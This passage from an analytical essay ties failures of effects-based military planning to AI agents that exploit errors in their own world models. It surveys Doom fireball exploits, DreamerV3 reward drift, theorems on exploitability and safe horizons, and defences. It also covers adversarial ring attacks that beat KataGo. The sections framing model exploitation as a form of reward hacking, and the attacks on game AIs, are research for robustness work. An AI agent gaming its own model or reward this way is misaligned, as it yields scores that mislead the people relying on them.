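Their argument explains Hezbollah's success well. Bill Moore, who had trained in EBO, saw the same mistake in other American operations. He commented in Small Wars Journal's *Assessment of Effects Based Operations* (2008) that American forces had tried to defeat insurgents by killing or capturing key individuals, as though an insurgency were a power grid. He thought both the idea and its practice were flawed.

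The argument is less convincing when applied to actual power grids, and Van Riper did not extend it to them. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he agreed that Warden and Deptula had been right to make targeting officers think about systems, and that Joint Forces Command's version of effects-based operations had done the most damage. So he and Deptula disagreed less about physical effects than their language suggests. The more serious disagreement is over whether planners can use the method to predict what people will do.

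Deptula blamed Joint Forces Command for turning a way of thinking into a checklist of dozens of steps. Two Air Force colonels, Paul Carpenter and William Andrews, made a similar case in Joint Force Quarterly's *Focus on Land Warfare* (2009), which printed their article next to Van Riper's. They argued that the command had made a valuable concept unusable by promising impossible predictability and tying the concept to the computer models of ONA and SoSA. They considered EBO "combat proven" in Iraq in 1991 and Serbia in 1999, but Mattis had cited both wars as examples of precision strikes alone being ineffective.

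Statements from 2001 by Deptula and the command's officials support the charge that the command promised more than he had. Jeffrey Hukill, a retired Air Force officer, also defended the original idea in the Armed Forces Journal article, quoting an Air Force manual in which prediction "can never be a perfect science". The quotation is weaker evidence of what the early advocates believed, because Hukill wrote that Air Force doctrine did not explain EBO well until 2004, and joint doctrine not until 2006. He added that the Air Force had objected strenuously to ONA, but mostly in academic and doctrinal circles where few people heard the objections.

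But removing ONA and SoSA would not have prevented the worst predictions. About a decade before ONA existed, air planners hoped that a blackout would turn Iraqis against Saddam, and nothing in Matthews's account suggests that Halutz relied on such a database.

It is also hard to say what would count as evidence against EBO. Wilf Owen, whom a reader quoted in Small Wars Journal, complained that its supporters claim successes for EBO in hindsight and dismiss failures as "poorly done" EBO. By 2013 the Air Force had made this problem worse by describing the effects-based approach as a way of thinking that required no particular strategy and could even include attrition. Thinking about the end before choosing the means is good advice, but no lost campaign could show that it was wrong. A war can test the stronger claim that planners can predict how leaders and societies will respond to an attack.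 Iraq and Lebanon count against that claim, and Serbia is hard to interpret.

Paul Davis of RAND had proposed an alternative in 2001. *Effects-Based Approaches to Operations* (ed. English and Coombs, 2008) quotes his observation that an EBO movement was already "well underway". Davis took the aim of EBO seriously but wanted models that represented uncertainty and adaptation. In practice, this would mean considering several ways the enemy might respond and looking for a plan that does reasonably well against most of them.

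Israel's original pair of plans worked somewhat like this, although nobody seems to have presented them that way. Suppose, with invented scores, that bombing alone is worth 100 if Hezbollah collapses and 0 if it fights on. Bombing while the reserves assemble is worth 80 if Hezbollah collapses, because mobilising is expensive, and 50 if it fights on, because the army is then ready to invade. Bombing alone has the higher expected score only if the chance of collapse is above about 71%, so a planner who is less confident than that should call up the reserves.

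This is better than relying on a single forecast, but it still depends on thinking of the right responses, and Hezbollah had six years to come up with one that was not on the list. Hezbollah, like Speer's ministry, could choose its response to defeat the attack, so it is safer to compare the worst results, which are 0 for bombing alone and 50 for the combined plan. More elaborate models would not resolve Mattis's objections about command, because every extra response gives the staff more to analyse. Colonel J. F. Cottingham, writing in the English and Coombs volume, thought that applying EBO to all the instruments of national power would have to wait for tools that could make it practical.

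### What stayed in doctrine

Mattis could not change the doctrine of all the services on his own authority. The Joint Staff gave him some support by pointing out that most of EBO had never entered joint doctrine. The Army had already decided in 2007 that EBO had no place in its doctrine, though it still told commanders in its 2008 operations manual to study political, economic and social conditions. Joint Forces Command closed in 2011.

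Joint doctrine kept the word "effect". Michael Adams, an Air Force officer writing in War Room, explained that it means the physical or behavioural state of a system that results from actions or other effects. Planners still use effects to connect tasks with objectives and to watch for unintended consequences.

NATO had its own effects-based approach to operations, which Mattis deliberately left alone because it focused more on coordinating military and civilian efforts. Deptula said in 2013 that both ground and air commanders had embraced effects-based thinking at recent NATO conferences. But he was its leading advocate, and commanders can support an idea at a conference without it becoming doctrine.

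Adams thought effects were still a useful idea. He also warned that planners who try to account for every unknown effect end up with paralysing analysis and "impossibly complex models".

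## AI agents that exploit errors in their own world models

German industry and Hezbollah both upset an attacker's plans by adapting to them. Model exploitation can make an AI agent's plan fail even without an adversary, because the agent's search favours actions that look good only because its world model is wrong about them.

Model exploitation is much easier to study than a failed air campaign because a researcher can run the same policy repeatedly in both the model and the real environment and compare the scores. In most experiments the "real" environment is a video game or a physics simulator, but the agent still has to learn how it works from experience.

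### Learning a model and training inside it

An agent can learn by trial and error in the real environment, but it may need millions of attempts, which is slow and, for a robot, expensive. A model-based agent uses its real experience to learn a world model and then practises in the model, where attempts are faster and cost less.

DreamerV3 is a well-known system of this kind. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), DreamerV3 trains a world model on real experience, then uses it to generate imagined trajectories, which predict states, rewards and whether the episode will continue. It uses these trajectories to train an *actor*, which picks actions, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow. The improved actor then collects more real experience, and the cycle repeats.

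Other agents use the model when they decide what to do, trying out several sequences of actions in it and carrying out the start of the best one. A prediction error then affects the next action, whereas an agent that trains on imagined trajectories builds such errors into its actor and critic.

World models usually learn to predict the next state in recorded behaviour, often an expert's. An agent then uses the model for something it did not learn to do, searching for whatever actions score best, whether or not an expert would ever take them. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's errors on expert recordings with its errors on action sequences chosen by a planner. In a block-pushing task, the errors were larger on the planner's sequences. Such errors also accumulate, because each prediction starts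 from the one before.

### The fireballs that went out

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gave an early and clear demonstration of an agent exploiting errors in its own world model. It used a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player tries to dodge fireballs shot by monsters across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counts as solving the task.

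They first recorded 10,000 games of random play. They trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a second to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. They trained a tiny controller with 1,088 parameters entirely on the second network's predictions. An evolutionary algorithm tried many versions of the controller and kept the ones that survived longest in the model.

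In early runs, the controller learned to move in a way that stopped the model's monsters from firing at all. If a fireball began to form, the controller could extinguish it by moving in a certain way. Moving like this has no such effect in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber thought the controller had reached situations that the random games did not cover, where the model's predictions were poor. The controller could also read the prediction network's internal state, which they compared to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

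Their remedy was to make the model less predictable. A setting called temperature controls how random its predictions are, and they trained controllers at five temperatures:

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers were nearly perfect in the model but slightly worse in the game than random play, which scores about 210. At 1.15, the model was harder than the game, and the controller scored higher in the game. Ha and Schmidhuber had to test the controllers in the game to learn that 1.15 was the best setting, and an agent with only its model to rely on would have chosen 0.10.

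At a temperature of 0.10, the model's monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, so almost any policy got the maximum score and the controller had nothing to learn. The controller didn't have to search for this error, whereas for the fireball trick it had to discover the movements that put fireballs out. Both failures produce a high score in the model and a low one in the game, so the scores alone don't distinguish them.

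### Imagined rewards and real ones

World models have improved greatly since 2018, but the survey *World Models* (2026) still describes model exploitation as a central concern. In the preprint *When the World Model Lies*, the independent researcher Khassanov (2026) measured how far imagined rewards can diverge from real ones. Khassanov trained DreamerV3 on AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot must navigate a maze with hardly any reward along the way. After 500,000 steps, the average imagined reward was 1.50, which was 50 times the average of 0.03 in the agent's stored real experience. In testing, the agent's return stayed below 0.05.

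The ratio is less informative than it looks, because it was already about 50 after 100,000 steps, when the imagined reward was only 0.10. The absolute difference grew from about 0.1 to 1.47. With a dense reward, which gives the agent frequent feedback, the difference stayed below 0.05. This suggests that the model overestimates rewards mainly when it has seen very few real ones. The overestimates may not have caused the agent to fail, however, since a maze with almost no feedback is hard for any agent.

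Khassanov also reported an early warning sign, based on a measure of how much the model's predictions change once it receives the next observation. The measure collapsed about 50,000 steps before the rewards drifted apart, and its correlation with the difference in rewards was −0.91. But in the published figures the measure falls throughout training while the difference rises, and any two series like that will be strongly correlated. Khassanov proposed three remedies and expected, based on a model's prediction, that together they would shrink the difference about 14-fold, but had not finished testing this.

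*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) trained a policy for a battle game with ten heroes entirely in a world model. As training went on, the policy won fewer real games, but nothing measured inside the model gave any warning. The policy's kills and deaths also fell, because it was learning to stop fighting. A comparison of each mechanic with the real game showed that the model reproduced towers, lanes and total damage but only 17% of real stuns. Heroes also died 2.4 times as often in the real game as in the model. The policy may have stopped fighting because attacking achieved little in a model where heroes rarely died.

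The remedy was to keep retraining the model on the policy's newest real games, which corrected the model's errors in the situations the policy reached. Training also kept the policy close to the best version so far, and replaced that version only when a new one won real games. Both measures require many real games.

### Two models that rank policies in opposite order

An inflated score does no harm by itself. If a model doubled the score of every policy, the agent would still choose the right one. The harm comes when the model puts policies in the wrong order, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, built their definition on this. Write J_T(π) for the total reward to expect from policy π if the world behaves as model T predicts. Two models T and T′ are *exploitable* if there are two policies π and π′ for which

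J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

Let T be the real world and T′ the agent's model of it. Suppose T is a maze and T′ is missing one of its walls. In T′, a route through the gap reaches the goal in three steps and the way round takes seven, so the short route ranks higher. In T, the wall blocks the short route, so the long one is better. The pair T and T′ is exploitable because the two routes rank in opposite orders.

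The definition copies an earlier one for reward hacking, except that its two rankings come from two models of the world instead of two reward functions. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes reward hacking as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues proved that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the agent has a large enough set of policies to choose from. The set is large enough if it contains some policy together with all the policies that differ from it by slight changes in the probability of each action. Any two models are then exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. The result still holds if the set contains only near-optimal policies, so an agent can't avoid the problem by becoming good at the task.

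The proof uses small changes to a policy. Under each model, changing the action probabilities in a particular direction raises the score fastest. If the two models' directions differ, some small change raises the score under one model and lowers it under the other, so the policies before and after that change form a misranked pair. Otherwise, the directions match throughout some region. Because the score is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, a match throughout one region means that the models rank every policy identically.

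A planner who compares only a short list of policies may avoid this problem, because the model only has to rank those policies correctly. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found no simple rule for when a finite list is safe and left the question open. A military staff comparing four plans therefore seems less exposed than a computer adjusting thousands of probabilities, although the staff can easily rank four plans wrongly too.

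### How far ahead it is safe to plan

Some misrankings are too small to matter, so Bhamidipaty and colleagues also asked when large ones are impossible. Their answer depends on three quantities, assuming that the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1:

- ε is the inversion that the designer will tolerate. A pair of policies counts as misranked only if the real world favours one by more than ε and the model favours the other by more than ε.
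- δ is the model's largest error in predicting the next state, over all situations and actions. If a door jams one time in a hundred and the model predicts that it never jams, the error there is 0.01.
- The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is a discount factor that makes each step's reward count a little less than the one before. With γ = 0.9 it is 10 steps.

The *safe horizon* is the longest effective horizon at which the theorem guarantees that no such pair exists:

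H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

If the designer will tolerate an inversion of 1, which is the most an agent can earn in a single step, the formula gives:

| Largest error δ | Safe horizon H |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 11 |
| 0.0001 | 101 |

Making the model a hundred times more accurate, from 0.01 to 0.0001, therefore extends the safe horizon only about ninefold.

The formula comes from a limit on how wrong the model's score for any single policy can be. For an effective horizon h, the simulation lemma puts that limit at B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ). With δ = 0.01 and h = 11, for example, B is 11 − 11/1.1 = 1. If the model scores one policy more than ε above another that is actually better by more than ε, its errors on the two scores must add up to more than 2ε, so at least one error must exceed ε. This cannot happen if B is no larger than ε, so setting B equal to ε and solving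 for h gives the safe horizon.

An example adapted from the proof shows how the effect of a small error grows with the horizon. An agent earns 1 at every step until it falls into a pit, and nothing afterwards. Walking on the left is safe, while walking on the right carries a 1% chance of falling at each step. The agent's model swaps the two sides, so the agent walks on the right. At an effective horizon of 11, the left is worth 11 and the right is worth 10, so the agent loses 1. At an effective horizon of 100, the left is worth 100 and the right about 50, so an error of one percentage point per step loses the agent about half the reward.

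The worst inversion is often much smaller than the theorem allows. Bhamidipaty and colleagues searched for exploitable pairs of models in a small invented world, with γ = 0.9. One pair had a largest error of 0.81 and a worst inversion of 0.66, where the theorem allowed about 8.8. Another pair had a smaller largest error, 0.64, but a worst inversion of 4.35, where the theorem allowed about 8.5. The largest error is therefore a poor guide to how badly a particular model will mislead an agent.

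### What the theorem leaves open

The result that exploitation is unavoidable shows only that the agent's world model ranks at least one pair of policies in the wrong order. The agent may never compare those two policies, and it may still choose an excellent one.

Conversely, an agent that stays within the safe horizon can still lose more than ε. In the pit example, with an effective horizon of 11, suppose the model gives both sides a 1% chance of a fall, while the true chances are 0% on the left and 2% on the right. The largest error is still 0.01. Both sides are worth 10 in the model, so the agent may well pick the right, whose true value is about 9.2, over the left, whose true value is 11. The loss of 1.8 exceeds the tolerance of 1, but this is not an inversion under the theorem because the model values both sides equally.

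Designers would also have trouble using the formula, because δ is the worst-case error, which they rarely know. If a model of a maze is perfect except for one missing wall, δ is 1, and the safe horizon falls to 2 steps if ε is also 1. The theorems also cover only worlds with finitely many states and actions, which excludes, for instance, a robot whose joints can take any angle in a range.

The most important limit for comparison with war is that T and T′ are both fixed. The probability of the next state depends on the current state and the action, but not on which policy the agent has adopted. An opponent who studies the policy and changes behaviour because of it, as the German armaments ministry did, changes T itself. Bhamidipaty and colleagues mention the Lucas critique as a related problem in economics, but their safe horizon is based on a comparison of two fixed models. A fairly safe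 inference is that a short horizon and a small δ measured before the opponent reacts guarantee nothing afterwards.

### Penalising uncertainty

The most common defence is to make the agent pessimistic wherever its model is uncertain. A designer trains several models on the same data. Their predictions tend to be similar where data are plentiful and differ where data are scarce, so the designer subtracts a penalty from the reward in proportion to how much the predictions differ. If a shortcut has a predicted reward of 10 but the models' predictions about it differ widely, the penalty might lower its score to 4, below a familiar route worth 7.

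There is some evidence that disagreement is a useful signal. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) studied a group of critics that each estimated future reward in a task where a simulated dog has to run. The critics disagreed more in episodes that went badly, with correlations between −0.80 and −0.93 depending on the planner. Their disagreement correlated less strongly with the size of their errors, at 0.46 to 0.68. Critics or models that learn from the same data can also share a mistake. If none of the recordings they learn from shows a door jamming, every model may confidently predict that doors never jam.

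Pessimism can also make an agent worse. When Spieler and Behnke added their penalty to an existing system, TD-MPC2, its scores fell in all three groups of tasks. A second system, BMPC, improved slightly in two of the three. Setting the penalty takes judgement, as does filtering imagined experience. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that a strict filter throws away useful practice, while a loose one lets in states that the model cannot predict.

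A pessimistic agent also learns less about the world. *Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the same cautious policy collects the real data, the agent keeps returning to places its model already predicts well, and the model never improves elsewhere. Their system adds a second policy that explores situations that are uncertain but from which the main policy can probably recover. This second policy controls 150 of the 500 steps in each practice episode. They report better performance for the same amount of real experience, but deliberately entering uncertain situations is riskier with a real robot than in a simulator.

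Some researchers would drop the penalty. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) argues for a Bayesian treatment of uncertainty with long imagined trajectories, and proves that the Bayesian approach does better in some cases.

### Short plans, often revised

If errors accumulate over a long plan, the agent can make shorter plans and observe the world more often. In *model predictive control*, the agent plans several steps ahead, carries out the first one or few, observes what happened and plans again from there. A wrong prediction about the tenth step does little harm if the agent replans nine times before reaching it.

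Parthasarathy and colleagues measured how much this helps. They tested one planner on three simulated tasks, with and without replanning. They also tested a version of the world model that they had trained to withstand small disturbances:

| Success rate | Pushing a block | Maze | Getting past a wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, one plan | 54% | 24% | 10% |
| Original model, replanning | 76% | 68% | 80% |
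| Retrained model, one plan | 82% | 70% | 34% |
| Retrained model, replanning | 92% | 94% | 94% |

Replanning alone raised the success rate on the wall task from 10% to 80% with the original model, although the model's predictions had not improved.

Spieler and Behnke checked their own system, Dream-MPC, for exploitation of model errors and found little. The system takes five candidate plans from a trained policy, adjusts each slightly to raise its predicted score, carries out the first action of the best one and plans again. They compared predicted and actual returns on a task in which a two-jointed pendulum has to swing upright, and the differences were small. They attributed this to the short planning horizon and probably also to replanning.

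This is a good reason not to assume that every planner with an imperfect model will badly exploit the model's errors. But the result comes from one task, with three training runs and ten test episodes for each, and Spieler and Behnke noted that models of other environments might be less accurate. Dream-MPC in this version also evaluates its model only 75 times per decision, compared with 120,000 times for an older planner called PlaNet, and its plans stay close to what the trained policy would have done. A lighter search has fewer chances to find an error, which may also be part of the explanation.

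Planning too few or too many steps ahead can hurt an agent's performance. A rival to Dream-MPC that planned only one step ahead did worse than its underlying policy would have done with no planning. When Spieler and Behnke made Dream-MPC plan further ahead, its performance fell in some environments, possibly because the model had not been trained on predictions that long.

Some agents apply the same idea during training by starting each imagined trajectory from a state they actually visited and stopping after a few steps. A second survey, *Physical AI* (2026), calls this a useful compromise, because longer trajectories can teach the agent more about distant consequences but expose it to accumulated errors and model exploitation.

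Replanning does not help if every new plan relies on the same misleading score. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang tested replanning agents on a deceptive navigation task with two rooms and a distant door. The usual kind of score is a single number computed from the model's internal representation, and the best of these led to success in 26.5% of attempts. Success rose to between 78.8% and 92.7% when a planner chose waypoints and a simpler controller steered between them. This suggests that the world model was good enough and that the earlier failures came from how the planner used it.

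Frequent correction also requires that mistakes be reversible and that results be seen quickly. An agent controlling a simulated pendulum can swing it back after a mistake, and it sees the pendulum's position after every step. The commanders who sent bombers to Schweinfurt could not undo their mistakes or quickly see the results of their raids.

### Planning for the worst plausible model

*Robust planning* gives up on a single model. The designer specifies a set U of models that could be true, and the agent looks for the policy whose worst result across the set is best:

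max over π of (min over T in U of J_T(π))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a long route always earns 8. A shortcut earns 11 if it is safe, 10 if there is a 1% chance of getting stuck at each step, and 7.3 if the chance is 5%. If the evidence shows that the chance is at most 1%, the worst result on the shortcut is 10, so the agent takes it. If the evidence shows only that the chance is at most 5%, the worst result is 7.3, so the agent takes the long route. If the shortcut was in fact perfectly safe, the agent has earned 3 less than it could have.

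By the same rule, Israel's combined plan ranked above bombing alone. Nothing in a maze is trying to make the worst model come true, so robust planning there is often more cautious than necessary. It is better suited to a capable opponent, provided the set of models includes the opponent's actual response. Applying robust planning to the war in Lebanon is again an inference.

Parthasarathy and colleagues applied a related idea to the model instead of the plan, producing the retrained model in the table. During training, they slightly altered each state and action in the direction that most increased the model's error, and trained the model to predict correctly anyway. This removed many of the small irregularities that a planner could exploit. But the gains depended on the planner. With a simpler optimisation method, replanning with the retrained model lowered success on the wall task from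 32% to 14%.

### Repairing the model with human judgement

Penalties and short horizons limit the damage from a wrong model but don't correct it. Collecting more real data corrects it, but the data may be dangerous or impossible to get. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposed asking people instead. Most people cannot demonstrate how to control a robot arm, but they can see at once that a cup should not pass through a table.

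In this method, an annotator sees two short trajectories generated by the model and picks the more realistic one. The model is then trained to give the chosen trajectory a higher probability. Annotators have to judge realism because, if they were asked which trajectory better reached the goal, one that cut through a wall would often win, and training on those labels would make the exploitation worse.

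The probability that the model assigns to the annotator's choice is

P(first preferred to second) = logistic(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂),

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the two trajectories. The logistic function turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. RENEW, the full method, trains several models and starts most of its trajectories where they disagree, so that annotators do not waste effort on things the model already gets right.

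With 1,600 labels, RENEW raised the accuracy of a model of 10-by-10 mazes from 87.6% to 97.2%, while the same number of labels on evenly chosen trajectories raised it to 93.2%. RENEW's advantage was smaller in 20-by-20 mazes (94.9% against 93.2%). On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, RENEW improved the original model, while labels on evenly chosen trajectories made it worse.

A model built from nothing using preferences needed about a million labels to match one trained on 1,000 recorded transitions, because each label records only which of two trajectories is better. The labels in those tests came from a program that knew the true rules of the game, so the tests do not show how reliably people would choose. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured the repaired models by their accuracy and remaining uncertainty. Improvement on these measures is a reasonable sign that an agent would find less to exploit,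 but its planner could still find a single remaining hole in a wall.

They also list the case of a robotaxi that kept driving with a pedestrian trapped underneath, because its software did not model that anyone could be there. This looks more like missing knowledge than exploitation, since nothing suggests that a search favoured driving on because of the error. It is also harder to repair with labels. Annotators can reject trajectories in which pedestrians vanish, but if the model cannot represent a person under the car, their labels cannot add the missing variable.

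The method works best for errors that anyone would notice, such as an agent walking through walls. People are much less reliable judges of how an enemy will behave. If the intelligence cell's staff in Millennium Challenge had compared two imagined versions of the battle, they would probably have marked the one with couriers and signal lamps as less realistic.

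## Go programs beaten by opponents trained against them

An AI agent can come across errors in its own world model by accident, but an opponent can look for them deliberately. Go is useful for studying this because a Go program has the exact rules and can compute the board after any move. If it plans badly, the error is in its estimate of who is winning or its prediction of the opponent's replies.

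In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty.

### How KataGo pictures its opponent

KataGo, which the programmer David Wu released in 2019, was the strongest public Go program when researchers began to attack it. It learned by playing tens of millions of games against itself. Its neural network gives a probability for each possible move and estimates the chance of winning from the current position.

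Before it moves, KataGo grows a tree of possible continuations, adding one position with each *visit*. When KataGo is to move at position x, the search follows the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + α · p(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))

V(c) is the average estimated chance of winning in the positions examined after c, and p(c) is the network's probability for c. S counts the positions examined from a given point onwards, and α controls how much the search explores. Suppose α is 1 and the search has made 100 visits beyond x. A move with V = 0.6, p = 0.5 and 60 visits scores 0.68. Another with V = 0.5, p = 0.1 and only 3 visits scores 0.75, so the search tries that one next.

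On the opponent's turns, the search uses the same network to look for the move that is worst for KataGo. The simulated opponent's moves therefore depend on KataGo's own evaluation of the board. If the network wrongly rates a group as safe, the search spends little time on the moves that would capture it, whichever side is to play.

There was some reason to hope that self-play would remove such weaknesses, since any flaw that KataGo could find in its own play would make it lose games in training. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

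### Training against a frozen program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested that hope by training an *adversarial policy*, a policy for making a particular opponent play badly. It started from random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. They began with early versions of KataGo that used no search and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

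The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. The adversary's search therefore used that network to predict KataGo's replies. KataGo predicted the adversary's replies as if the adversary were another copy of KataGo, which is close to what Van Riper called mirror-imaging.

Their first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but the adversary lost every game once the researchers added a few lines of code that restricted KataGo's passing.

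They trained again against the patched program and got a much more serious attack. These are the results of the second adversary against KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo plays better than any human when it uses more than about 128 visits per move. At 10 million visits, it takes more than an hour to choose each move on a good home computer.

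The adversary played ordinary Go badly. It played more than 2,300 games on a public server and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it as both Black and White.

KataGo beats professionals but loses to the adversary, which loses to beginners. People usually measure a program's strength by its *average-case performance*, which is its win rate against the opponents it normally meets. Its *worst-case performance* is its win rate against whichever opponent does best against it. A program can have a high average and a very bad worst case. As an invented example, suppose a program wins 99.9% of its games, and then one opponent in 10,000 learns an attack that beats it 97% of the time. Its average falls by only about a hundredth of a percentage point, but its worst case is now 3%.

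### The groups that KataGo misjudged

The adversary won by capturing groups of stones that were connected in a ring. It first placed a small group that looked dead and let KataGo form a ring around it, then surrounded the ring from outside over the next hundred moves or so. KataGo usually rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

In one game that an expert analysed, KataGo could have saved its ring as late as move 188, and a person who had played for a few months might have found the right move. KataGo could often have escaped by capturing the small group inside the ring.

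Wu suggested that information travels round the ring inside the network, which has no way to detect when that information returns to a point already counted. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe. Nobody has confirmed this explanation, but there is good evidence that the ring is the problem. When the researchers changed the colour of one stone in a real position, which broke the ring but hardly affected the state of the game, many versions of KataGo evaluated the board very differently.

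Mistaken expectations about the opponent explain only part of the failure, because KataGo misevaluates these boards whoever is playing. Such rings are very rare in normal play, so the network's self-play training included few of them.

### A person learns the attack

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to play the same way without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest on the server. He even won after giving it nine handicap stones, a head start with which a human professional would almost never lose. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move.

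In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in his favour, while KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. According to 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, Shin started the deciding game 18.5 points ahead with an estimated 99% chance of winning, and both sides then mostly contested territory. Beating KataGo at ordinary Go requires roughly that kind of advantage. Pelrine won from a far worse starting position, although the versions and time limits differed.

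The computer adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained on. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program. Even these few wins are surprising, because the adversary played at a beginner's level and was predicting KataGo's replies rather than those of its actual opponent. People adapted the strategy more successfully and used it to beat several other leading programs, including FineArt and Sai.

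### What more search repaired

Extra search made KataGo harder to beat. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win against an earlier version of the adversary. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them.

But the adversary had also trained against versions that searched more. In its wins over KataGo at 10 million visits, the decisive mistake came about eight moves before the capture, compared with about six in its wins over a version with much less search. The longer delay makes the danger harder to find, because the search has to follow the right sequence further before the network evaluates a position with the stones captured. When the researchers gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions it had lost at 1 million, it still chose a losing move in all five.

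### What retraining repaired

In December 2022, Wu began *adversarial training*, which means training a program on examples of attacks against it. About 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against a version of KataGo that used search. KataGo's type of network could therefore represent those positions correctly, so its earlier losses came from a lack of the right training rather than from model misspecification.

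Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the new version. The retrained adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring. Its win rate against the old KataGo fell from 97% to 56%, so the training had partly replaced one specialised attack with another.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined three defences, including Wu's continuing retraining of KataGo on hand-picked positions. For another, they ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo.

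The third defence was a new program that used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and Wu thought this might lead KataGo to learn a local rule for judging groups that fails on large ones. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. With enough search, the new program played at about the level of top humans.

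New adversaries beat all three. The last column gives the computing used to train each adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, as a share of the computing used to train its target. A dash marks a combination missing from the main results.

| Defended program | New attack | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits | Share of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
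| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from the ninth round | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | – | – | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. The blunder is hard to explain, since the network receives information about which moves this rule forbids. The other successful attacks used rings of different shapes. These shapes pose nearly the same problem to a human, but what the networks learned about one did not carry over well to the next.

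Each defence worked against the attacks it had trained on. After Wu added examples of the two December attacks to KataGo's training, the gift attack's win rate fell to 0% and the ring attack's to 3%. But Tseng and colleagues beat the new version by adapting an older adversary. This took 293 GPU-days (days of work by a single graphics processor), compared with over 41,000 to train KataGo itself.

After the nine rounds, more search could protect the program from some attacks, as the drop from 81% to 4% shows. The rounds also seem to have made it somewhat weaker in ordinary play, since it lost 66% of its games to the KataGo network it had started from.

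The 467% figure for the vision transformer overstates the computing needed for that attack, because most of it had gone into the original adversary. Adapting that adversary took less computing than training the new program had. The result rules out convolutional networks as the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspected self-play, because a program that plays only against itself is unlikely to explore strange positions.

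### Results since 2024

The May 2024 network is the newest version of KataGo in these experiments, and there seems to be no comparable test of a later one. In August 2026, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people could beat the best Go programs by pretending to be idiots, even after giving the programs a nine-stone handicap. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report of the remarks, describes chaotic moves that lead the program along until it loses. This sounds like the ring attack, but the account is anecdotal and includes no version numbers or win rates.

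Tseng and colleagues had hoped that training against a varied population of opponents might work better than self-play. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared methods of this kind in a fighting game. Two of them, League and PSRO, produced agents that were harder to exploit than one trained as a single player. But a newly trained opponent still learned to beat every agent more than half the time, and people could win fairly consistently by defending and using well-timed low kicks. Because these results come from a different game, they do not settle what would happen in Go.

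### How much the attacker's advantages matter

The Go experiments are strong evidence that a program can be far better than any human on average and still lose to a beginner-level opponent who knows its weakness. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, though they acknowledged that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable.

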